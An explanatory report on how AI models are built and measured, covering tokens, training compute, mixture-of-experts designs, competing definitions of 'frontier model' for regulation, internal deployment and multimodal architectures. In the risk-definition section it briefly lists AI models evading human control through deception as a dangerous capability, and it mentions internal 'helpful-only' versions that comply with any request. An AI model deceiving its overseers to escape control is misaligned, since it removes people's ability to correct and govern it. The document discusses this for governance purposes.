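# Frontier, fine-tuned and open AI models: what the terms mean and what follows from the differences

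## Weights, training and compute

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A fine-tuned model is made by training an existing model further. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download, in the form of its weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs. The three terms describe how capable a model is, how it was made and who can get it, so more than one can apply to the same model.

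Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has been called both open and frontier. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), is subtitled "Open Frontier Intelligence", and both adjectives had some basis in the summer of 2026. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that the company put the weights online on 27 July. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 points on its index of general ability, fourth of 580 models, when the top closed model had 59.9. At the end of August, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) described in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their firm, Applied Compute, had trained a coding agent starting from the published weights. That agent is a fine-tuned model, and if a team trained a similar one and published its weights, the model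 could be called frontier, fine-tuned and open.

### Parameters and tokens

A language model is a long, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, commonly called weights. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion of them. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts their total size at about 1,250 gigabytes, at two bytes each. Anyone with the weights, a modest amount of code and enough hardware to hold them can run the model.

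Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a list of 128,000 tokens that averaged 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, up from 3.17 with the list for Meta's previous model. The same English text therefore yields about a fifth fewer tokens under the newer list, so when two developers compare how many trillions of tokens they trained on, the same count can represent different amounts of text.

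### Pretraining

Training begins with weights that are close to random. The training program feeds in a batch of text, and at every position the model produces a probability for each token on its list being the next one. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for one in a thousand. The program then uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. It adjusts all the weights accordingly and moves on to the next batch.

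*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training DeepSeek's larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million. With one update to the weights per batch, that is at least about 350,000 updates. The model learns facts only indirectly, because knowing them improves its predictions. If its weights hold nothing about Mongolia, for example, it will predict sentences about the country's capital poorly, and training will keep adjusting the weights to reduce that error. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to store a great deal of such knowledge. What they store depends on the training data. Meta's mix for Llama 3 was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English.

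Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not necessarily answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce four more, as if continuing an exam paper. The meaning of "base" has also become less clear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a "base" model that, before release, was trained on 17.5 trillion tokens of general material, then on 290 billion to lengthen the passages it can handle, and then on a further 280 billion in a stage it calls reasoning.

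### Post-training

Meta's engineers use "post-training" for any training outside pretraining, and it usually combines three methods. Developers first train the model on a small set of good example answers, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. Next, in preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker can be a set of software tests, a known solution to a maths problem or, where no simple test exists, another model that grades against a list of criteria. The small open model described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) went through all three in that order. DeepSeek took a less direct route with V4,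 training separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then training one model to imitate them all.

Post-training can take very little compute. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining at 2,664,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), the extension to longer texts at 119,000 and post-training at 5,000, or 0.2% of the total. The post-training figure slightly understates the compute needed, because part of the process consisted of copying the reasoning of another DeepSeek model, R1, and the tally covers only V3's own training. The share also varies between models. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company gave Large 4 three extra weeks of training before publishing the weights in October 2026, and that the model's coding and cyber-defence scores rose.

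Developers of open-weight models often publish both a base model and a post-trained version. Meta, for example, released Llama 3.1 405B, the base model, and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. People who chat with a model nearly always use a post-trained version. Scores for the two versions can rarely be compared directly. Instella-MoE averages 76.7 as a base model and 73.2 after post-training, but the averages cover different tests, so the lower score does not show that the model got worse.

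### Running the model

When somebody uses the model, a program splits the request into tokens, uses the weights to calculate probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Conversations don't change the weights. Longer answers require more passes through the weights and therefore more computing. Developers make use of this extra computing by training models to write out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-V4-Pro offers three levels of reasoning effort with the same weights. At the highest level, DeepSeek also adds an instruction before the user's text telling the model to think exhaustively.

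An instruction of that kind is called a system prompt, and a company can rewrite it overnight to change how its product behaves without changing the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model, but not the system prompt or any database of documents that the software consults. The system includes the model and all of these, along with tools, filters and the interface. Meta, for instance, supplies a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to screen Llama's inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it produces a different model even if the name on the website stays the same.

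### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining a short formula gives a good estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters at work on each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). As a token passes forward through the model, each of the $N$ parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ operations. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights. This takes about twice as many operations, $4N$, bringing the total to about $6N$ per token. The backward pass takes more because at each layer the program has to compute how the loss depends on both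 the weights and the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue to the layer below.

Llama 3.1 405B is the simple case, since all its parameters work on every token. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Meta gives the same figure. Its engineers measured about 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, training would take about 67 days without a break, though the actual run had many interruptions.

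Most of the recent models in this section have a different design, the mixture of experts. Each layer of a language model contains an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward part into many small blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a layer has 384 such blocks plus one that always runs. In most layers, a small component called a router scores each of the 384 against the current token. The six with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The term "expert" is somewhat misleading, because nobody assigns a block to a subject such as chemistry or French, and the selection happens again for every token at every layer. Without correction, routers tend to send all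 tokens to the same few blocks. In V3, DeepSeek countered this by slightly lowering the score of any overloaded block and slightly raising the score of any idle one.

The saving is large because the experts hold nearly all the weights. In a typical layer of DeepSeek-V3, they account for 11.3 billion parameters, compared with 0.19 billion for attention. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for a given token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is sparser still, with 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters active, according to its model card. The saving does not extend to memory, because whoever runs the model must keep every expert loaded in case it is needed for the next token.

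For the formula, $N$ is the active count, a convention that *UberWeb* (2026) also follows. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Using the total parameter count of 671 billion by mistake would inflate the answer 18-fold. The estimate can be checked against the 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports. If the estimate is right, each chip performed about 340 trillion operations per second, which is close to what Meta measured on its own chips.

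Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are from 2024 and are used here only for the arithmetic. The table compares them with GPT-3 and two open-weight models from 2026, V4-Pro and Trinity Large. The GPT-3 figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The American company Arcee AI describes Trinity Large in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | 6ND, in FLOP |
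|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

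Trinity Large is almost exactly the size of Llama 3.1 405B and took about a twenty-ninth of the compute.

These results should be given to two significant digits at most. Developers do not agree on how to count $N$. The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), for example, has 3.31 billion active parameters, or 3.75 billion if one includes the table that turns input tokens into numbers. The formula also ignores the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama's main training run, on passages of about 8,000 tokens, this omission comes to roughly 4%. It would be serious on passages of a million tokens, although DeepSeek began training V4 on much shorter ones and designed its attention mechanism to reduce this work. The formula covers only one successful pretraining run, so it leaves out post-training, abandoned attempts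 and earlier experiments. Regulators still find it good enough. A worked example in the European Commission's guidelines, which appears in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which matches 6ND.

DeepSeek-V3 has higher reported test scores than Llama 3.1 405B, although Llama used more than eleven times as much compute and would rank far above it by that measure. DeepSeek reports 75.9 for V3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Meta reports 73.3 and 51.1 for Llama. Each company tested its own model, so the smaller gap, on MMLU-Pro, may mean little, but neither result suggests that V3 is at an elevenfold disadvantage. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports a similar result within DeepSeek's own range, where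 a base model with at most 16 billion active parameters performs on a par with V4-Pro's base model, which has 49 billion. The paper attributes this partly to better selection of the training data.

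## Three ways to define a frontier model

Whether DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 405B was closer to the frontier in 2024 depends on whether one measures results or inputs. Definitions of "frontier" differ on this, and on whether the word should refer to danger. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, found no agreed definition. The ones they collected are based mainly on relative capability, risk or training compute. They also list critics who reject the term as hype that draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

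### Relative capability

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023 and funded by AI companies' membership fees, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, or tests for high-risk capabilities. In December 2026, for example, a frontier model would have to beat the best results from all models that were in wide use by December 2025. The threshold rises whenever a stronger model completes its first year in wide use.

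The Forum wrote this definition for membership purposes and made it wider than "state of the art" to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

A narrower definition appears in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which leading AI companies made at an international summit in May 2024. The commitments apply to general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this covers only the best model and its equals, and the text doesn't specify how or when to compare them. This vagueness did little harm because the commitments were voluntary and each company was making promises about its own models. A regulator would need a more precise definition. Even so, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) adopt nearly the same words in *From Principles to Rules*, a chapter on regulation,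 and trace them to the British government's introduction to its 2023 summit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine AI companies' safety and security. Its definition covers general-purpose models and systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues regard this as close to the Forum's definition, differing mainly in that it includes systems.

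The two definitions can also give different results when a developer delays a release. Suppose a laboratory finishes a record-breaking model in October 2025 and puts it on sale in April 2026. By December 2026 the model has been in wide use for only eight months, which is too short to raise the Forum's threshold. But it has already raised the auditors' threshold if "state-of-the-art" includes models that nobody outside the laboratory could use.

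*Regulating the AI Frontier* (Toner and Fist, 2023), a summary of a series of expert workshops, distinguishes a "thin" frontier that includes only unprecedented models from a "thicker" one that also includes models slightly behind them. The Seoul wording fits the thin frontier, and the twelve-month versions fit the thicker one.

A weakness of all relative definitions is that a model can leave the frontier category without becoming any less capable. For example, a 2026 model that can guide a non-expert through making a dangerous pathogen would no longer be a frontier model in 2028 if several better models had been on sale for more than a year. Defenders of relative definitions generally accept this because they want the category for a different purpose. Brundage and colleagues argue that people understand the most capable models least because those models are new. *Legal Considerations for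 Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with American chemicals law, under which a company needs a licence to make any substance that is not yet on the regulator's list. Once regulators know a model well, they can drop it from the frontier category and deal with its known risks in some other way.

Toner and Fist also favour a moving definition, mainly to help governments see where the technology is heading. They add that governments will probably also have to manage dangerous models that are older or narrow, perhaps under separate rules. The argument for letting the 2026 model drop out of the definition therefore depends on how good those separate rules are.

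Another problem, which Brundage and colleagues concede, is that a twelve-month margin depends on the pace of progress. If scores stall, few models beat last year's best result because it is close to this year's. After a jump in scores, many models qualify, including some that are far from the best.

### Risk to public safety

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) was written for governments that might want binding rules. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include enabling a non-expert to design new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic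 cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

"Frontier AI Regulation" uses "could" rather than "do" because many of the precautions it proposes, such as risk assessments, have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. Its view in July 2023 was that no broadly capable model had yet reached the dangerous level, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. Anderljung and Brundage co-wrote both this paper and the 2026 auditing paper, so the risk and relative definitions do not come from opposing groups.

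Under a risk definition, a model doesn't stop being a frontier model just because somebody releases a better one. Toner and Fist observe that such a definition would in time include models far behind the state of the art, which is not what "frontier" normally means. That is an advantage for anyone concerned with public safety, and the objection is mostly to the word "frontier". Anderljung and colleagues do allow models to leave the category as society builds better defences or learns that a feared risk was overestimated.

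The more serious difficulty is measurement. Anderljung and colleagues admit that no rigorous method exists for predicting whether a planned model will be dangerous. Bullock and colleagues point out that capabilities generally cannot be measured until training is over, and that risk is harder to measure than capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares AI with aviation. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail, but nobody has such records for AI.

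The definition can also discourage testing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that if a law applies only once a developer has found a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The word "could" reduces this problem, since the law would then apply before any discovery, but regulators would still need a way to decide which models could be dangerous.

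Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a regulator could take the most capable model that testing has shown to be safe and exempt every model expected to perform worse. The exemption would grow as testers cleared stronger models. But it is hard to predict which models will perform worse, because a new model with a better algorithm may surpass the safe one even if it uses less compute and less data.

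Developers' safety policies mostly use a compromise. They require the company to take extra precautions once a model has certain capabilities, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. According to the Forum's brief, such capabilities are more closely linked to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than the probability of harm. But they can't be tested until a model exists, so they are of little help in deciding whether someone may start training one.

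Despite these problems, a risk definition can exclude a highly capable model that has proved to be low-risk, as Bullock and colleagues note. A relative definition would include that model because of its scores, and a compute definition would include it because of the compute used to train it.

### Training compute

Anderljung and colleagues discuss the option of treating every foundation model above a fixed amount of training compute, for example 10²⁶ FLOP, as potentially dangerous. The American government adopted that figure in an executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and several laws now use fixed compute thresholds too. Bullock and colleagues call compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

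A compute threshold is appealing mostly for practical reasons. Developers plan their compute before training starts, so they know early whether a rule will apply. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would have cost roughly $100 million or more in compute alone, which put universities and small firms far below the threshold. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could track the physical resources that large training runs need and roughly predict a model's capabilities from them. According to Bullock and colleagues, the most capable models of 2024 had used at most 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold, so nobody yet had experience with a model above it.

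That last advantage did not last long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so a threshold set above every model in late 2023 would be far below the leading models by late 2026. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado (2026) identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to cross the threshold and expects many more to follow.

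Developers have also learned to get more capability from each FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested a compute threshold that falls by a formula as models improve. But the threshold would have to rise with spending to keep the category small and fall with efficiency to keep dangerous models in it, so no single number can do both.

It's also unclear which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that post-training, which the 6ND formula leaves out, had grown from about 1% of training compute to between 10% and 20%. They also ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, and whether a run that failed and restarted should count twice. A lot of capability can come from outside the main training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways of building a model with frontier capabilities below a threshold: fine-tuning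 a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding an existing one, and using more compute each time the model answers.

Toner and Fist expect companies under strict rules to look for such routes. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large payments into smaller ones. A developer doing something similar would be hard to catch, because the authorities in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

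Most defenders of compute thresholds propose them only as a first filter, which is a more modest claim than critics suppose. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call a threshold an "initial filter". The Forum's brief says this is at best what a threshold is useful for, and *Beyond Training* keeps it as a preliminary screen despite its criticisms. A model above the threshold is examined more closely, and what happens next depends on the results. This answers the complaint that a threshold includes harmless models, since the only consequence is some unnecessary testing. Capable models below the threshold remain a problem, because nobody is obliged to test them.

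### Five cases

The table applies the three kinds of definition to five models as of the second half of 2026, using 10²⁶ FLOP as the compute threshold.

| Model | Relative capability | Risk | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model on sale | Yes | Yes, as a precaution | Very likely, but developers rarely publish the figure |
| A leading open-weight model (Kimi K3) | Yes with a twelve-month margin; no if it must match the best | Yes, as a precaution | Probably not |
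| A leading model from 2023 (GPT-4) | No | Doubtful | No |
| A narrow scientific model (AlphaFold) | Usually no, because it is not general-purpose | No, even if dangerous | No, unless biological models have a lower line |
| A small distilled model | Depends on its scores | Depends on which abilities it kept | No |

Kimi K3 came close to the best model on the Artificial Analysis index without matching it, and it almost certainly beat every model that had by then been on sale for a year. But it probably falls short of the compute threshold. By the 6ND formula, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in pretraining, nearly five times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The fourth-ranked model in the world may therefore fall below a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models. A model can also fit a definition but not its intended use. K3's performance would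 satisfy Brundage and colleagues' definition, but they designed their audits for closed models, which auditors need special access to examine. Open weights often make that access unnecessary.

Most people would have called GPT-4 a frontier model in 2023, but it did not clearly qualify under the risk-based definition. Anderljung and colleagues, writing four months after its release, did not think any existing model was dangerous enough, and directed their proposals at the next generation. If GPT-4 had turned out to be dangerous enough, it would still count as a frontier model under this definition today, no matter how many better models had followed.

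AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is not a frontier model under most definitions, which require generality. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models, even dangerous ones, because, they argue, people who build a model to design toxins intend or at least foresee the harm, so more targeted laws suit the case better. They include a general model that somebody could fine-tune into a dangerous narrow one. Toner and Fist leave open whether narrow models count. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general figure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes models at the frontier of "specialized domains" and sets no compute threshold, so a leading protein model could qualify.

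Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Maldonado lists it as one way to derive a capable model from a larger one at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's small reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, however they were trained, show that a compute threshold can miss highly capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 there within months. They think both were probably below 10²⁶ FLOP. A relative test on a broad set of benchmarks might also miss such a model if it were excellent at mathematics but weak at everything else.

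### Unreleased models

The best model in existence is often not on sale. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparations before it released GPT-4. More recently, Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Anthropic published Mythos's benchmark results, including a large jump in cyber capabilities, before release.

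Companies may keep more models internal in future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. This is a small sample of opinion, but one participant described a plausible mechanism, in which a company trains a large model, keeps it internal because it is expensive to run and rivals could distil it, and sells smaller models distilled from it. A definition based on a compute threshold would then cover the internal model but not the smaller ones that customers use.

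None of the definitions requires a frontier model to be on sale. A compute definition covers a model because of its training, whether or not it is released. Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to be able to tell whether a model is covered before training begins. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the Seoul companies promised to protect "unreleased model weights" and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine models that a company uses only internally. The Forum mentions wide deployment only for the older models with which a model is compared, so the model being assessed may be secret.

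Unreleased models cause trouble when they set the threshold. If "the most advanced models" include one that a laboratory has kept secret, the best model on sale may not meet the Seoul definition, and nobody outside that laboratory would know. The Forum's definition avoids this problem because outsiders can test every model that has been in wide use for a year.

Benchmark scores also don't capture part of what makes an internal model risky. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which companies use for research and which comply with any request. An internal system may also have access to private code and permission to launch training runs. It can therefore be more dangerous than the product customers get, even if both come from the same model and score the same.

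"Internal" also has competing definitions. Kwon and Casper use it for systems that only the developer's organisation can use. Charnock and colleagues use it for any model that does privileged work inside the laboratory, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not customers can use it too. Under the narrower definition, a model stops being an internal deployment once it goes on sale, even if the same engineers keep using it for the same work.

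### Models, systems or developers

A set of weights can do more with tools, other models to work with, or more computing time per answer. For this reason the Seoul commitments and the auditing paper refer to systems as well as models, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* adds groups of cooperating agents and robots. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. The drawback of defining systems is that companies constantly change their prompts and tools, and somebody then has to decide whether the result is a new system that needs a new assessment.

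Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question by defining developers instead of models. In their illustrative wording, a law would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare such companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drugmaker, by contrast, can seldom make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory, and regulators approve medicines one by one. Some risks have little to do with any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Rules for developers could deal with both, and the company could report regularly on everything it was training, storing or using, without having to establish which models were new.

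One objection to a spending rule is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less. They think the largest companies would still need special rules then, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Cheap and capable models make this a real gap, because a spending rule would cover a small distilled model made by a giant company but not an identical one made by a start-up.

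Rules can select companies by their models but apply to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law that covers any company that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP and regulates its conduct as a whole. Brundage and colleagues select companies by the performance of their models and systems, but want auditors to look at the whole organisation. Their definition of a developer also includes anyone who significantly extends an existing frontier model by training it further. Applied Compute, which trained a coding agent from Kimi K3's weights, could be a frontier developer under this definition, whereas the spending rule would cover it only if it spent more than $1 billion a year.

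## How one model handles text, images, sound and actions

A language model first looks up each text token in a table, which gives a list of several thousand numbers called a vector. The later layers work only on vectors, which need not come from text. If a developer can turn pieces of a picture or a recording into vectors of the same length, the same network can process them alongside words. A model that takes in or produces more than one medium is called multimodal.

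### Turning pictures and sound into tokens

LLaVA, the research model in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is an early example whose steps are easy to tell apart:

1. Software cuts the picture into a grid of square patches, 14 pixels on each side.
2. An image encoder turns the patches into vectors. LLaVA uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions.
3. A projection multiplies each vector by a matrix of learned weights, which gives it the same length as the language model's own token vectors.
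4. The language model processes the picture's vectors and those of the user's question as one sequence, and predicts the answer token by token.

People call the vectors from step 3 "image tokens", although, unlike text tokens, they don't come from a fixed list. For example, two patches in slightly different blues give slightly different vectors.

The number of tokens depends on the size of the picture and of the patches:

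$$\text{image tokens} = \lceil w/p \rceil \times \lceil h/p \rceil$$

Here $w$ and $h$ are the width and height in pixels, $p$ is the side of a patch in pixels, and the brackets mean rounding up. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. OpenAI bills 1.2 tokens per patch, so the picture uses 1,229 tokens and costs about 1.2 cents at $10 per million tokens. Anthropic uses 28-pixel patches for its Claude models, and the same picture takes 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens.

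Doubling both sides of a picture quadruples the number of patches, so providers set limits. OpenAI's "high" setting allows 2,500 patches. A picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels would need 4,096, so OpenAI's software shrinks it to 1,600 by 1,600 before the model processes it. This removes about 39% of the pixels and may make small print unreadable.

A model divides sound into slices of time, much as it divides an image into patches. Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model that Google released in 2026, divides recordings with 16,000 samples per second into slices of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds. According to *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), each slice becomes one token, a vector of 3,840 numbers. A minute of speech therefore takes 1,500 tokens, while a transcript of it, perhaps 150 words long, would take about 200.

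### Joined and native models

Developers of a model like LLaVA can reuse an image encoder and a language model that others have already paid to train. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages of training. Developers first keep both networks frozen and train only the projection on captioned pictures, until the language model can reproduce the captions. They then fine-tune the projection and some of the language model's weights on questions about pictures paired with good answers, many of which GPT-4 wrote. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) notes that most multimodal language models still follow this general plan.

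The alternative is to train one network on mixed media from the start, as Meta did with Chameleon in 2024. Models like Chameleon use an image tokeniser, which replaces each piece of a picture with the nearest entry from a fixed list of visual patterns. The developers add those entries to the list of text tokens. The network can then predict the next piece of a picture as it predicts the next word, so it can produce pictures as well as take them in. As Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, even these models depend on a tokeniser that was trained beforehand.

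Companies use "native" more loosely than researchers do. Shukor and colleagues reserve it for models that learn from all media at once, without a ready-made language model or image encoder. Google calls the whole Gemma 4 family "natively multimodal" in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), but only the 12B model meets the stricter definition. The other four have image encoders whose weights stayed frozen during pretraining.

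Shukor and colleagues, most of them at Apple, wanted to know whether a separate encoder is worth having. They trained 457 models, mostly with between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters, on captioned pictures, web pages that mix pictures with text, and plain text. In their late-fusion models, an image encoder processes the picture before the main network receives it. In their early-fusion models, the patches enter the main network after a single multiplication. To compare the two at equal compute, they extended the 6ND formula to include the encoder:

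$$C \approx 6 \times (N_v D_v + N D)$$

where $N_v$ is the number of parameters in the encoder and $D_v$ is the number of image tokens it processes.

For the same compute, the two designs reached about the same loss. Early fusion did slightly better at small model sizes, needed fewer parameters, used less memory and trained faster. After fine-tuning, the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored nearly the same on questions about pictures, averaging 47.6% for early fusion and 46.8% for late fusion.

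The late-fusion models in that comparison also started from random weights, so the result doesn't show that joining ready-made parts is a mistake. Another of the team's experiments is closer to the choice most developers face. It compared a model trained from scratch with one that started as a language model, already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion tokens, but it might need as many as 1 trillion on mixed pages and plain text. A developer who already has a good language model can therefore save a lot of training by attaching an encoder to it. The case for an encoder is much weaker for a developer starting a new pretraining run, at least at the sizes in the study. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and every picture was only 224 by 224 pixels, or 256 tokens. Larger pictures would give an early-fusion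 network far more tokens to process.

Gemma 4 12B is a somewhat larger trial of early fusion. A single multiplication with 35 million parameters replaces the 550-million-parameter image encoder of the bigger Gemma 4 models, and the model has no audio encoder. Harwath and colleagues found that its early layers learned to do an encoder's job anyway. They ran 1,000 speech recordings through the model, pairing each with several different texts and pictures, and measured how much the vectors for the speech changed depending on what accompanied it. The vectors hardly differed in the first 12 of the 48 layers, as one would expect if a separate encoder had processed the speech alone.

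The researchers then tested the model on 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a recording. The model was just as accurate when they processed each medium separately through the early layers and combined the results afterwards. So about a quarter of the network's layers do work that a ready-made encoder could have done. Those layers also did worse on some standard tests than encoders with far fewer parameters.

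A similar division of labour appears in mixture-of-experts models. In the models Shukor and colleagues trained, the routers tended to send image tokens and text tokens to different experts, especially in the early and final layers. Letting the router choose the experts worked better than assigning experts to each medium by hand.

### Producing pictures, speech and actions

A model like Chameleon makes a picture by predicting image tokens one at a time, which a decoder turns into pixels. Most dedicated image and video generators instead use latent diffusion, which Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) calls the "de facto standard". The generator starts with a compressed picture that is pure random noise. Over many steps, a network guided by the user's prompt removes a little noise from the whole picture at once, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels. For speech, a model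 can predict audio tokens that a decoder turns into a waveform, or it can write text for a separate text-to-speech model to read aloud.

A model can take actions by writing text. To use a tool such as a web search, it writes the tool's name and inputs in an agreed format. Gemma 4 has special control tokens for this. A program outside the model recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

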